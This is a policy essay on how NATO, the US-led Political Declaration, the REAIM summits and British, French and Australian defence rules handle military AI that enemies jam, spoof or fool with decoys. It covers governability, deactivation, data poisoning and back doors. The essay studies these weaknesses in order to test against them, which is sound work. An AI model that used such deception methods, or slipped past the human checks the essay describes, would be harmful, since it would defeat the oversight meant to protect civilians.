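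Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, considers what a drone should do when its signal returns. A drone may correctly stop attacking when it loses its link and its position fix. But if it regains full permission at the first clean reading, an enemy can influence when it is free to fire by jamming it in pulses or feeding it one convincing false position. Oktenli's rule is to "contract immediately, but recover deliberately". The drone should lose permission to attack as soon as a necessary condition fails, and regain it only after steady readings over some period, confirmation from an independent source, new input from an operator, or a combination of these.

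One objection is that an enemy could then jam continuously to create a safe zone. Oktenli replies that the drone could still navigate, track its target and relay data, and might still attack some kinds of target if several onboard sensors agreed. This only partly answers the objection, because an enemy that mainly wants to stop the attack would often succeed. But he is right that full permission to attack doesn't defeat the jamming either, and only lets the drone attack on worse information.

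Oktenli's proposal is easier to test than most policies on human control. Testers would jam and spoof the drone and record what its software permitted at each moment. He doesn't want the same time limits for every weapon, since a gun facing a mass attack needs to recover faster than a drone near civilians. A programme could set its own limits and, for example, fail any drone that keeps permission to attack for more than one second after losing its link, or regains it before 30 seconds of consistent readings.

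## Reliability and governability in NATO, US-led and REAIM commitments

Under Oktenli's rule, a drone stops attacking as soon as it loses its link or its position. NATO's similar but broader principle of governability means that people or built-in safeguards can detect when a system isn't behaving as intended, and can disengage it or switch it off. NATO pairs it with reliability, which means that a system has clearly stated uses and that testers check its safety, security and robustness within them. Versions of both ideas appear in American policy, in the US-led Political Declaration on military AI and, less clearly, in the REAIM summit documents.

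Testing for reliability can reveal that a weapon is easily deceived before anyone uses it. If testers fly the launcher-hunting drone over lorries carrying racks of drainpipes and it attacks them, engineers can correct the software. If the testers never think of drainpipes, the army has to rely on governability, which means someone must notice that the drone is attacking lorries and stop it.

Noticing an error is hard because a deceived weapon can appear to be working normally, and its records may show only a routine attack on a launcher. If a drone strikes a vehicle every two minutes and the operator takes five minutes to recognise the first mistake, the drone will already have made three wrong strikes. Neither NATO's principles nor the Political Declaration sets a time limit for noticing an error or stopping the weapon.

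The two safeguards also tend to miss the same disguises. Suppose 100 disguises would fool the drone, and testing finds and corrects for 90 of them. If operators notice half of the remaining ten in time, five still work. But operators probably learn about disguises from the same catalogue the testers used, so they may notice only one of the ten, and nine would still work.

### From the American principles to NATO's

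NATO's principles closely follow the American wording, with one significant difference. In October 2019 the Defense Innovation Board, a committee of outside advisers to the U.S. Department of Defense, proposed five ethical principles for AI. In the board's supporting document, *AI Principles*, "reliable" meant that the department should test the "safety, security, and robustness" of its systems. When the department adopted the principles in February 2020, it replaced "robustness" with "effectiveness". *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, the department's announcement, gives no reason for the change.

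A drone that finds 95 out of 100 launchers on a quiet test range is effective there, but the result doesn't show how it would perform against an enemy that uses paint and drainpipes to fool it. A strict tester could still measure effectiveness under attack, and Directive 3000.09 separately requires AI in American weapons to be robust. The change therefore matters less in the United States than in countries that copied the principle without the directive.

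In October 2021, NATO's defence ministers endorsed six principles that included "robustness". The US State Department then used "effectiveness" in the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*.

| Text | What testing should cover | What should happen after unintended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Advisers' proposal, 2019 | Safety, security and robustness | "Human or automated" disengagement or deactivation |
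| US principles, 2020 | Safety, security and effectiveness | Ability to disengage or deactivate the system |
| NATO principles, 2021 | Safety, security and robustness, including through certification | Ability to take steps such as disengagement or deactivation |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Safety, security and effectiveness | Ability to respond, for example by disengaging or deactivating the system |

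All four confine testing to well-defined uses. The Defense Innovation Board recognised part of the problem with this when it warned that traditional test methods are insufficient for some machine-learning systems, partly because it can be "incredibly difficult" to define where they will operate. It also thought that adequately testing many AI systems working together might be impossible.

The board suggested testing a system automatically throughout its life on hypothetical cases, which could make governability more useful. The launcher-hunting drone could classify stored pictures of disguised lorries before each flight, and stay on the ground if it got too many wrong. This would catch a faulty update that made the drone easier to fool, but it wouldn't reveal a disguise missing from the stored pictures.

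The words "human or automated" also disappeared after 2019. Neither the US nor the NATO principle specifies who or what must disengage the system, so a missile that can detect a fault and disable itself might comply without a radio link. Governability is therefore compatible with the argument that jamming makes live human control unworkable. NATO's principle of responsibility doesn't require live human control either. It requires "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility, which a commander can have even if nobody can stop the missile.

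### What NATO's strategies say about interference

NATO treats enemy interference mainly as a problem of reliability. The public summary of its 2021 AI strategy predicts that hostile actors will try to exploit defects in allied AI, and commits members to "strive to protect" AI from interference, manipulation and sabotage, in line with the reliability principle. The summary doesn't give interference as a reason for human control. It also recommends security certification requirements, including threat analysis frameworks and audits for "stress-testing". Such a framework could describe what an enemy knows and what resources it has, which most military AI policies leave out.

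The full strategy may be more specific, but the Montreal AI Ethics Institute noted that NATO published only a summary. A summary of the alliance's 2022 plan for autonomous systems comes closer to addressing decoys. In it, NATO calls for protection against "interference and deception in our systems" and applies the six principles to autonomous systems that use AI. NATO also promises to align with the guiding principles from the Geneva talks, which include the clause on hacking and data spoofing.

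NATO revised its AI strategy in July 2024. The public summary has a section on "minimising adversarial interference", but its three paragraphs are about international norms, disinformation and strategic foresight. The summary doesn't repeat the earlier proposals for security certification and stress-testing. This may reflect the revision's focus, since Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) described generative AI as a top priority, though generative AI hasn't made weapons harder to deceive. The summary is more useful on testing. It says that allied facilities need to be able to test AI under varied "technological, procedural and operational conditions", which could reasonably include the presence of an opponent.

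### The unfinished certification standard

In October 2022 NATO's defence ministers approved a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, to which each ally nominates a member, to put the principles into practice. Its main early task was to develop a certification standard for responsible AI. NATO (2023) announced that the board had started work on 7 February and that the standard was due by the end of the year. In late November a senior official still expected it to be ready on time, according to C4ISRNET's *NATO to update artificial intelligence strategy amid new threats* (2023).

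The standard doesn't seem to have appeared. In May 2024, *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO*, by NATO adviser Nguyen (2024), presented the board's aims but didn't mention a finished standard. The revised strategy of July 2024 listed "standards, assessment templates, review processes" among the outcomes NATO wanted. NATO's web page *Innovation and technology adoption* (2026), updated on 9 November 2026, still lists the board, and its detailed timeline records the start of work on the standard but not its completion. NATO may have circulated a version internally, but almost three years after the deadline, manufacturers and the public apparently have no such standard to check a weapon against.

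Even a finished standard might not have helped much against decoys. In describing the board's work, NATO calls the standard a "process standard", meaning it would govern how developers work rather than how well their systems perform. The maker of the launcher-hunting drone could follow it by analysing the threats, documenting the trials and appointing a responsible official, and still deliver a drone that attacks every lorry carrying drainpipes. Such a standard could prevent this only if it included a step to set an error limit and reject any system that exceeded it.

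The standard would bind only NATO's own organisation, but the allies own nearly all of the alliance's weapons, and their use of the board's tools is optional. Within NATO, project leaders assess their own compliance with the principles. The board must also avoid raising "unnecessary barriers" to adopting AI quickly. That instruction is reasonable for software that sorts invoices, but a hurried project leader could use it to argue against a demanding deception test.

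NATO has made more visible progress on test sites. By March 2024 its innovation agency, DIANA, had a network of 182 test centres. In June 2025 six allies agreed to create a network of "innovation ranges", and in March 2026 the range for uncrewed systems in Latvia began its first test campaign. NATO doesn't state on its web page whether the campaign included jamming or decoys. The alliance also plans to spend more than $40 billion over five years on defences against drones, with a marketplace of NATO-tested systems. Allies could also use those defences to red-team their own drones. For example, engineers testing a new jammer against target drones at the Latvian range could also test it against an ally's attack drone.

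### The Political Declaration of 2023

The State Department launched the Political Declaration at The Hague in February 2023 and completed it that November. Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* covers the first version, which included the American phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and a clause on human control over nuclear weapons. The final text omits both and calls for personnel to exercise "appropriate care" and to understand a system well enough to make informed judgments about its use. A government could therefore endorse it without accepting any particular human role in an attack.

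Three of the ten measures in the US-led Political Declaration are the most relevant to deception. Under these measures, states should subject the safety, security and effectiveness of military AI to "appropriate and rigorous testing" within its stated uses and throughout its life. They should adopt safeguards against failure, such as the ability to detect unintended consequences and deactivate a system. They should also train users to resist automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. This training could help an operator question an attack on what a system has identified as a launcher. None of the ten measures mentions an enemy, although the word "security" implies that someone may try to interfere.

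Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, explain why some of this wording is vague. Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons, helped develop the declaration. It covers payroll software as well as weapons, and they write that testing should be more rigorous where failures would be more serious. By that standard, an armed drone should face far stricter tests than payroll software. But a state could test its drone against a single decoy and still call the testing appropriate, and the declaration doesn't require it to reject a drone that fails.

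Steene and Jenks also give an example of a safeguard that needs no human. Space rockets can carry AI that monitors the flight and, if something goes wrong, destroys the rocket faster than a person could. The comparison works for faults that sensors can recognise, such as a rocket leaving its path, but a drone that has mistaken a lorry for a launcher has no similar signal that it should destroy itself.

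States that endorse the US-led declaration promise to publish "appropriate information" about how they carry it out. The number of endorsers grew from 32 on 1 November 2023 to 47 within weeks (Vergun, *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*), and to 58 a year later.

It is unclear whether the present US government still supports the declaration. Under the department's new name, the Pentagon's CDAO still bases its Responsible AI Toolkit on the principles behind the declaration, but the United States declined to join a similar international text in February 2026. If the government no longer supports the declaration, the follow-up meetings will probably suffer most, because the United States was supposed to convene them.

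### The REAIM summits

The Netherlands and South Korea started the REAIM summits as a separate effort that also includes companies, academics and campaign groups. At the first summit, in The Hague in February 2023, 57 states agreed on a "Call to Action", according to Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*. They included the United States and China but not Russia. DutchNews.nl's *Dutch, US sign call to action over responsible use of AI* (2023) quotes its call for "appropriate safeguards and human oversight". Much of the rest is about continuing the discussion. REAIM (2023) also acknowledged that the use of military AI differs from state to state.

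The Seoul summit of September 2024 produced a more detailed "Blueprint for Action". Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI in Military* (2024) reported that 61 of the 96 countries present supported it, including the United States, while China and about 30 others did not. RSIS (2025), a Singaporean research school, judged it a step up from The Hague's text. The blueprint refers to "human judgement and control over the use of force", which goes further than the Political Declaration. REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* is weaker on testing, because states committed only to further discussion of measures such as rigorous test protocols. The blueprint also asks that personnel be able to understand and "trust" the outputs of military AI, but personnel facing an enemy with decoys also need to know when not to trust those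 outputs.

The third summit, in A Coruña in February 2026, was the first to name the threat in some detail. Its "Pathways to Action" (REAIM, 2026) describes it as critical to consider "adversarial manipulation of data, models and outputs". It also calls for research on robustness and measures against data poisoning, including by terrorist groups. It recommends that testing include certification "where appropriate" and tie each system to the uses for which testers have validated it, and that states update their risk assessments as "threat landscapes" change. Directive 3000.09 and the December draft from the Geneva talks call for new reviews only of modified weapons. Updated risk assessments would help to fill that gap, but they can take a weapon out of use only if someone is required to act on them.

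Under the A Coruña text, decision-support software should not replace human judgement, and the degree of human involvement should depend on factors such as the operation, the system's technical characteristics, and people's training and fatigue. The listed factors don't include enemy deception, although the preceding paragraph warns about it. A state that believes deception requires more human control could argue that the list isn't exhaustive, while a state worried about jamming could argue that an unreliable link is a reason for less human control.

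Support for the REAIM text fell as its wording improved. Only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the 2026 declaration at the close of the summit, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. The *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), published by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, now lists 45, including Ukraine and 24 of NATO's 32 members but not the United States, China, Poland or any of the Baltic states. The text isn't binding, although a Beijing Daily reporter quoted in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* explained the American decision as a refusal to accept binding rules. The wording on deception is also too mild to have driven many governments away. In RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), Manoj Harjani and Mei Ching Liu point instead to the summit's delay and to worsening relations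 between the United States and both China and Europe.

They also compare the text with *Responsible by Design*, a September 2025 report from the Global Commission on REAIM, an expert body linked to the summits. By their account, the commission based its work on the principles that international law applies, that design and testing should be systematic throughout a system's life, and that people should exercise "informed human agency". The word "informed" is helpful because an operator looking at the same decoy as the drone has agency but little information.

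The A Coruña text reflects two of the commission's five core recommendations, those on grounding military AI in law and ethics and on national policies that guarantee human responsibility. It leaves out the other three, which were for a binding agreement on human control over nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue, and a network of experts. As RSIS summarises them, none of the five would set a limit on how easily an enemy may deceive a weapon. The expert network could still have helped by giving countries without large test centres access to people who know how decoys work.

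### Judging the commitments by the six elements

| Element | NATO's 2021 principles and strategy | Political Declaration | A Coruña text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Interference, manipulation and sabotage | None named | Cyber threats, data poisoning and adversarial manipulation |
| Measure | None | None | None |
| Threshold | None | "Appropriate" safeguards | Requirements "proportionate" to benefits and risks |
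| Test method | Recommends security audits for "stress-testing" | "Rigorous" testing, with no method | Testing within defined uses, with no method |
| Assessor | NATO or national certification procedures | Senior officials oversee weapons | No named body |
| Consequence of failing a test | None | None | None |

NATO's text comes closest to a testable requirement, because it names certification procedures and a kind of security test. But it sets no measure or threshold, so a certifier who saw the drone attack three disguised lorries couldn't tell whether the drone had failed. The earlier REAIM texts are less precise. The "appropriate safeguards" in the Hague text have no threshold, and the Seoul text left the test protocols for later discussion.

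Governability would be fairly easy to test. Officers could fly the launcher-hunting drone over lorries disguised as launchers without warning the operators, and record how often the operators noticed the drone's mistakes and how quickly they stopped it. A ministry might require operators to stop at least 45 of 50 mistaken attacks before the drone fired. If they stopped only ten, commanders would know that the off switch gave little protection against that disguise and would have to rely on limits set before launch. The test would also have to include some real launchers, since otherwise operators could pass by stopping every attack.

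### Do shared principles lead to shared standards?

Supporters of these texts can argue that governments can set numbers later, once they have agreed on what to measure. NATO describes its principles as a baseline that helps allied systems work together. *Responsible and Ethical Military AI* (Stanley-Lockman, 2021) describes how the Pentagon made "responsible AI" its framework for cooperation with allies as well as its own work. Steene and Jenks call the Political Declaration "only a first step".

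Common standards would be valuable if they allowed allies to combine test results. If ten countries each fly the drone over 300 altered lorries without a mistaken attack, their 3,000 tests together put the error rate below about 0.1%, compared with about 1% for one country alone. Each country would also bring disguises that the others hadn't considered. But the countries can combine their results only if they test the same version of the software, use a comparable mix of lorries, and count errors the same way. A shared promise to test "robustness" doesn't ensure this, because two laboratories can calculate different robustness figures from the same results.

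There is good evidence that the principles have influenced other policy texts. NATO adopted American wording on well-defined uses and deactivation, as did the later Political Declaration, which has 58 endorsers. NATO also extended its principles to autonomous systems. The Netherlands and South Korea sponsored UN General Assembly resolutions on military AI in 2024 and 2025, which RSIS describes as a way to bring ideas from the summits to more states. The 2025 resolution led to plans for an informal exchange among governments in Geneva in June 2026.

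There is much less evidence of influence on technical standards. The clearest attempt was NATO's certification standard, which seems to have stalled. The Political Declaration's follow-up work consists of expert exchanges, shared practices and training, according to UN Web TV's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. These activities may have improved some national test programmes without leaving a public record. Neither NATO nor the declaration's endorsers appear to have published a common deception test or an agreed error limit.

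NATO's 2025 plan for adopting new technology within 24 months includes "NATO standards of approval" meant to build trust in new products. If those standards specified a set of decoys, a red team's budget and a way of counting errors, each ally could choose its own error limit and still use the others' test results. A few allies buying the same drone could do this sooner by writing the test into their joint contract and refusing delivery if the drone failed.

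## British, French and Australian defence guidance

NATO's certification standard seems to have stalled, so Britain and France still rely on their own rules to decide whether a weapon is too easy to deceive. Australia, which is outside the alliance, also uses its own rules. All three want "assurance", meaning documented grounds for confidence in a system. The UK Ministry of Defence explained in *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) that without assurance, a ministry may use a system before it is safe or wait so long that it misses valuable opportunities.

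The rules matter most when a test goes badly. Suppose the launcher-hunting drone has done well in ordinary trials. Engineers then paint a pattern of stripes on the roofs of 50 lorries, and the drone's target-recognition software labels 40 of them as missile launchers, although a person looking at the same pictures sees lorries.

### What Britain requires

Britain set out five ethical principles for military AI in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022). The most relevant one calls for systems to be "demonstrably reliable, robust and secure". Detailed rules followed in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), better known as JSP 936. It uses "must" for compulsory steps and "should" for recommended ones. Several compulsory steps apply to the stripes:

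- The security analysis has to cover an adversary who causes a wrong answer with "a misleading input", as well as conventional security risks and poisoned data.
- The project team has to set performance targets for the conditions in which the system will operate, and demonstrate them with a level of confidence that matches the risk of failure.
- The team has to demonstrate that the system behaves safely when it meets inputs outside those conditions.
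- The official who owns the risk has to hear about every known vulnerability that remains.

The first step covers both intrusion and deception, so a team can't properly complete it by checking only the network. The second and third steps make the errors caused by the stripes hard to excuse. If the team included enemy paint in the operating conditions, the drone has almost certainly missed its performance target, since no sensible target would allow 40 mistakes in 50. If the team left paint out, the striped lorries fall outside those conditions, and the team has to show that the drone behaves safely around them, which it doesn't if it attacks them.

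However, a project that fails a requirement can still go ahead. JSP 936 allows "tailoring" where compliance may not be possible, as long as the team assesses and manages the extra risk. Its cover note calls the document an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools are unfinished, and tells teams that can't yet comply to understand the risk and plan a route to compliance. This is a fair way to introduce new rules, but a project manager in a hurry could respond to the stripes by planning a fix without making it. The ministry accepts that assurance will be too difficult to provide in some applications and that AI "must not be adopted" there, but it doesn't specify a threshold.

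JSP 936 calls for "meaningful human control" through whatever human involvement suits the context. The reason it gives is that only people can be morally accountable for what a weapon does, not that systems can be deceived. To address unreliable behaviour, it requires teams to constrain the system, which may mean restricting where it operates, for how long, or what it can do. This approach is closer to the ICRC's limits on use.

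### Who approves a British system

Each use of AI in British defence needs an ethical risk rating that combines the likelihood of harm with its severity. The organisation running the project can approve minor and moderate risks. Major risks go to a ministry-wide committee, and critical ones go to the second permanent under secretary, a very senior civil servant, or in exceptional cases to a minister. AI that produces "kinetic effects", which includes weapons, merits special attention, but the rating still determines who must approve it.

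The rating measures "residual risk", the risk that remains if all the controls work as intended. Suppose the team's control is an operator who checks every target before the drone fires. If operators catch 95% of the software's mistakes, two of the 40 striped lorries are still in danger. If they catch half, 20 are. The team could lower the drone's rating, and keep the decision away from ministers, by assuming that operators catch nearly every mistake. That is plausible for stripes, because people can still recognise a striped lorry, but less so if operators get a small, grainy picture and three seconds to decide. JSP 936 requires teams to involve users in testing, where the team could measure how many mistakes operators catch.

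Every organisation in the UK Ministry of Defence must also appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, and its executive board must send the second permanent under secretary an annual statement of ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence. By October 2025, 17 organisations had such an officer. But the ministry stresses that these officers don't develop, test or certify AI, and that local teams manage most of the risks. An annual statement can therefore confirm that the Royal Air Force has a sound procedure even if nobody has tested a particular drone over striped lorries.

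### Criticism and practice in Britain

The House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems published its report, *Proceed with Caution*, in December 2023, before JSP 936 existed. The committee concluded that the government had not lived up to its slogan of being ambitious, safe and responsible. It also called for an operational definition of autonomous weapons and standards for testing them.

The UK government declined to adopt a definition of autonomous weapons. This matters for treaty talks but makes little difference to spoofing with painted stripes, because JSP 936 applies to military AI whatever its level of autonomy. The *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* also warns that some adversaries may use AI in unsafe and unethical ways, and describes work with allies on international norms. Those norms would not constrain an adversary that uses only paint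 to spoof a system.

JSP 936 later addressed part of the committee's criticism by including real duties to test, but putting them into practice has been slower. The ministry's 2025 report describes implementation as "at a formative stage" and the translation of policy into guidance for specific uses as ongoing. Its organisations agreed that their greatest difficulty was a shortage of qualified people. The UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) record a warning that "Responsible AI is not free" and that budgets have to cover skills and technical assurance. A paper summarised in PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive* identifies eight areas of difficulty in applying the rules, including managing evidence. The ministry has not publicly released its toolkit for rating ethical risks, so outsiders can't check how it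 would rate a drone that confuses lorries with launchers.

According to the law firm Burges Salmon, a handbook from the ministry's Defence AI Centre gives suppliers an important indication of the evidence they will have to produce. Hogan Lovells' *AI in defence* reports that the centre also runs the AI Model Arena, which went live in March 2026. The UK Government describes the arena as a neutral way to compare up to 100 suppliers' models at a time on performance, reliability, robustness and security. If its robustness tests included painted vehicles, the ministry could reject the drone's software before paying anyone to build the drone. The arena is only an early filter, so fuller tests would still be needed before deployment.

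There is also pressure to move faster. The UK Government's *Putting artificial intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* calls for an "urgent and decisive step change" and announces a taskforce to deliver it. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* argues that recent British measures are substantial but still don't enable the Ministry of Defence to buy AI both safely and quickly enough for military operations. Its recommendations include more testing capacity for the ministry and contracts that require assurance throughout a system's life. Such a contract might require the drone's supplier to retrain the software when new patterns appeared, at no extra charge.

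### The French line between full and partial autonomy

France's defence ministry published the report of its AI task force in September 2019. The report based military AI on compliance with international law, sufficient human control and the permanent responsibility of commanders. The minister then asked a new ethics committee, the Comité d'éthique de la défense, for an opinion on lethal autonomous weapons. The committee published its opinion, *Avis sur l'intégration de l'autonomie dans les systèmes d'armes létaux*, in April 2021.

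The committee distinguishes fully autonomous weapons (SALA, from the French initials) from partially autonomous ones (SALIA) by whether they can change their own operating rules. A SALA can change its rules beyond the limits set for it and use force without a commander having assessed the situation. The French government has renounced such weapons. A SALIA can also identify and attack targets, but only in tasks a commander has assigned after assessing the situation, under set conditions and within a limited area and time.

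France draws this line in a very different place from the United States. A drone that searches a valley for an hour and attacks whatever launchers it finds is an autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09, but in France it could be a SALIA and therefore permissible. Summaries can obscure this difference. For example, EGE's *Cadre juridique, éthique et normatif* defines a SALA as a weapon that selects and attacks targets without sufficient human intervention, which could cover many more weapons.

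The committee warns that attackers might take control of a weapon or change how it selects targets, and that the lack of a final human check on firing could make this easier. It also lists poisoned training data, hidden back doors and decoys as dangers for machine learning. This is the most direct argument in the three countries' guidance that vulnerability to attack is a reason for human control. But the committee's main reasons for rejecting fully autonomous weapons are the chain of command, the constitution, the law of war and military ethics, all of which would still apply to a weapon that nobody could hack.

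The definition of a SALIA also requires technical guarantees or built-in features that prevent flaws and hijacking. The committee adds that the distinction between a SALIA and a SALA can't depend only on people using the weapon well. Making security part of the definition is a strong idea, but it leaves some weapons in neither category. The striped lorries don't make the drone rewrite its rules, so it isn't a SALA, and the French renunciation doesn't apply. But a drone with a known flaw doesn't fit the definition of a SALIA either. If "preventing flaws" meant preventing every flaw, no weapon would qualify, so someone has to decide which flaws are tolerable.

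The committee leaves that decision to "qualification", the process by which the French state checks that equipment meets its specification. It wants weapons validated before they enter service and throughout their lives, with a clear qualification process for any critical function that involves autonomous decisions. It also reports on an approach under which AI functions with a high potential impact and little supervision would need especially thorough qualification. The striped lorries are a good example, since the software chooses what to attack and may have nobody checking it. A strict qualification authority could reject the drone on that basis. But the committee's recommendations include no error rate and are only advisory. The trade publication ActuIA reported that the ministry promised to study the opinion carefully and restated its condemnation of fully autonomous weapons.

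The 2021 opinion also excludes software that only advises people. It wouldn't cover the same program if it put a red box around each suspected launcher and left an officer to order the strike. The committee's later opinion, *Avis sur l'usage des technologies d'intelligence artificielle par les forces armées*, covers military AI in general, including advisory software. It asks for testing, verification and validation in defined uses, and for new checks as systems and their uses change. The committee says the strictness of the evaluation should be proportionate to the benefits sought and the risks to avoid. It also wants soldiers to learn to detect when an AI function has become degraded, "polluted" or inadequate, to take over from it, and to keep the skills to fight without AI.

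The ministry's own guidance has moved towards speed, with an instruction of January 2024 setting out a strategy to accelerate the use of AI in defence. A dedicated agency followed that May to give the ministry sovereign control of the technology. This could help against deception, because a ministry that owns its software can retrain it without waiting for a foreign supplier, but it doesn't determine how many cases like the striped lorries are too many.

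### Australia's accountable officers

In a 2019 paper for the UN talks in Geneva, Australia described its approach as a "system of control", in which control over a weapon comes from many layers. These range from the law and the weapon's design, through testing, training and targeting rules, to reviews after an attack. No single layer has to catch every error. If the designers can't fix the drone's problem with stripes, a targeting officer can keep it away from roads, but only if they know about the test.

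In 2021, Australian defence researchers added three practical tools in *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, which was advice, not official policy. A project team uses the checklist to describe the military context, the decisions the AI supports, how the AI will work with operators, the countermeasures against misuse, and how testing will reduce the risk. The risk matrix is a table that lists an action, a timeline and a responsible person for each ethical risk. The third, a fuller assurance plan, is for projects with higher ethical risks.

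The stripes could be entered in the matrix as a row labelled "retrain on painted lorries", with an engineer's name and a date in June. If the drone still mistook 40 out of 50 lorries at the end of June, the row would stay open. An open row would be useful to an auditor, but it doesn't stop a project.

Australia's current policy is official but much less detailed. The Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) covers all AI in the department and the armed forces, though the signals intelligence agency has its own framework. It requires AI to perform reliably in well-defined uses, "with resilience to change or interference", and requires provisions for the risk of failure. The policy doesn't mention decoys, spoofing or adversarial inputs, but a painted roof clearly counts as interference. A reviewer could argue that a drone that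 is wrong 40 times out of 50 isn't resilient, but couldn't prove it because the policy sets no threshold.

The policy requires one identifiable "Accountable Officer" at each stage of a system's life to document and accept its risks, limitations and controls, and to pass these on before another officer takes over. This addresses a weakness of layered control, since a targeting officer cannot use a test result they never see. It also means that the stripes will most likely be described in a document and accepted as a risk by the officer who signs it. Having to sign may make that officer cautious, especially if a later inquiry could read the document.

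The Accountable Officer also chooses the "control model", which can range from direct human oversight to machines working with other machines. Under the policy, this choice depends partly on the system's limitations. Knowing that stripes can fool a drone would be a good reason to require an operator's approval for each target, while a drone without that weakness might need less supervision. Because control varies with the evidence of such weaknesses, a team that tests whether its system can be deceived may have to accept stricter control than a team that doesn't.

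### When the enemy has the paint

Suppose each country accepts the drone anyway, on the understanding that operators will check its targets. In the second week of a war, the enemy paints the stripes on hundreds of lorries, and the drone hits three of them.

| | Britain | France | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes found before service | The drone fails compulsory requirements, though the team can tailor them | Qualification could reject the drone | The drone arguably lacks the required "resilience" |
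| Record of the weakness | Compulsory report to the risk owner | Risk analysis and qualification recommended | Compulsory document, accepted by the Accountable Officer |
| Stripes found in the field | Out of use until reviewed, if the drone's behaviour is outside acceptable bounds | The commander can narrow or cancel the mission | Review after the incident, with no explicit duty to stop |
| Missing from the public text | The acceptable error rate and the toolkit for rating risks | The acceptable error rate and who can reject the drone | The acceptable error rate and who can reject the drone |

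Britain has the firmest rule at this stage. Under JSP 936, if a system in service behaves outside acceptable bounds, its users must withdraw it until officials at the appropriate level have reviewed it. They must also monitor whether its surroundings still match the conditions for which it was approved. Unlike the American rule on new senior reviews, the British rule can apply when only the enemy's behaviour has changed. It still depends on someone noticing that the three "launchers" were lorries, and on the team having defined the acceptable bounds before the war.

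The French recommendations rely more on the commander, who has to set the objective, area, time limits and rules of engagement for every mission. The chain of command must explicitly approve any new set of limits, however urgent the situation. The committee also wants lessons from operations to reach the technical and legal authorities, so that reports from the field would eventually reach the people who can retrain the software. Its possible safeguards include a device that destroys the weapon if it loses its communications link, although this would let an enemy destroy the weapon by jamming it. Another is to confirm orders by two separate means, which would make it harder for an intruder to forge one.

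Australia's policy calls for continuing assurance and for reviews after incidents. An officer who had accepted the risk of stripes, assuming they were rare, would have good reason to reconsider after three strikes and could ground the drone, though the policy doesn't require it.

All three countries share one check that can stop a weapon outright, the legal review of new weapons under Additional Protocol I. Their lawyers could rule out using the drone on roads where civilian lorries might carry the stripes, even if others had accepted the risk. But the lawyers need to see the test in which the software got 40 out of 50 lorries wrong. Australia tells its staff to seek legal advice at the earliest opportunity, and Britain at the beginning of a project, which may be years before an engineer thinks of testing the software on lorries with painted roofs. Both also provide for advice at later stages,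 and France can reopen its review when changes to the weapon or to doctrine alter what the weapon does. A new pattern on the enemy's lorries changes neither the weapon nor doctrine, so someone would have to ask the lawyers to look again.
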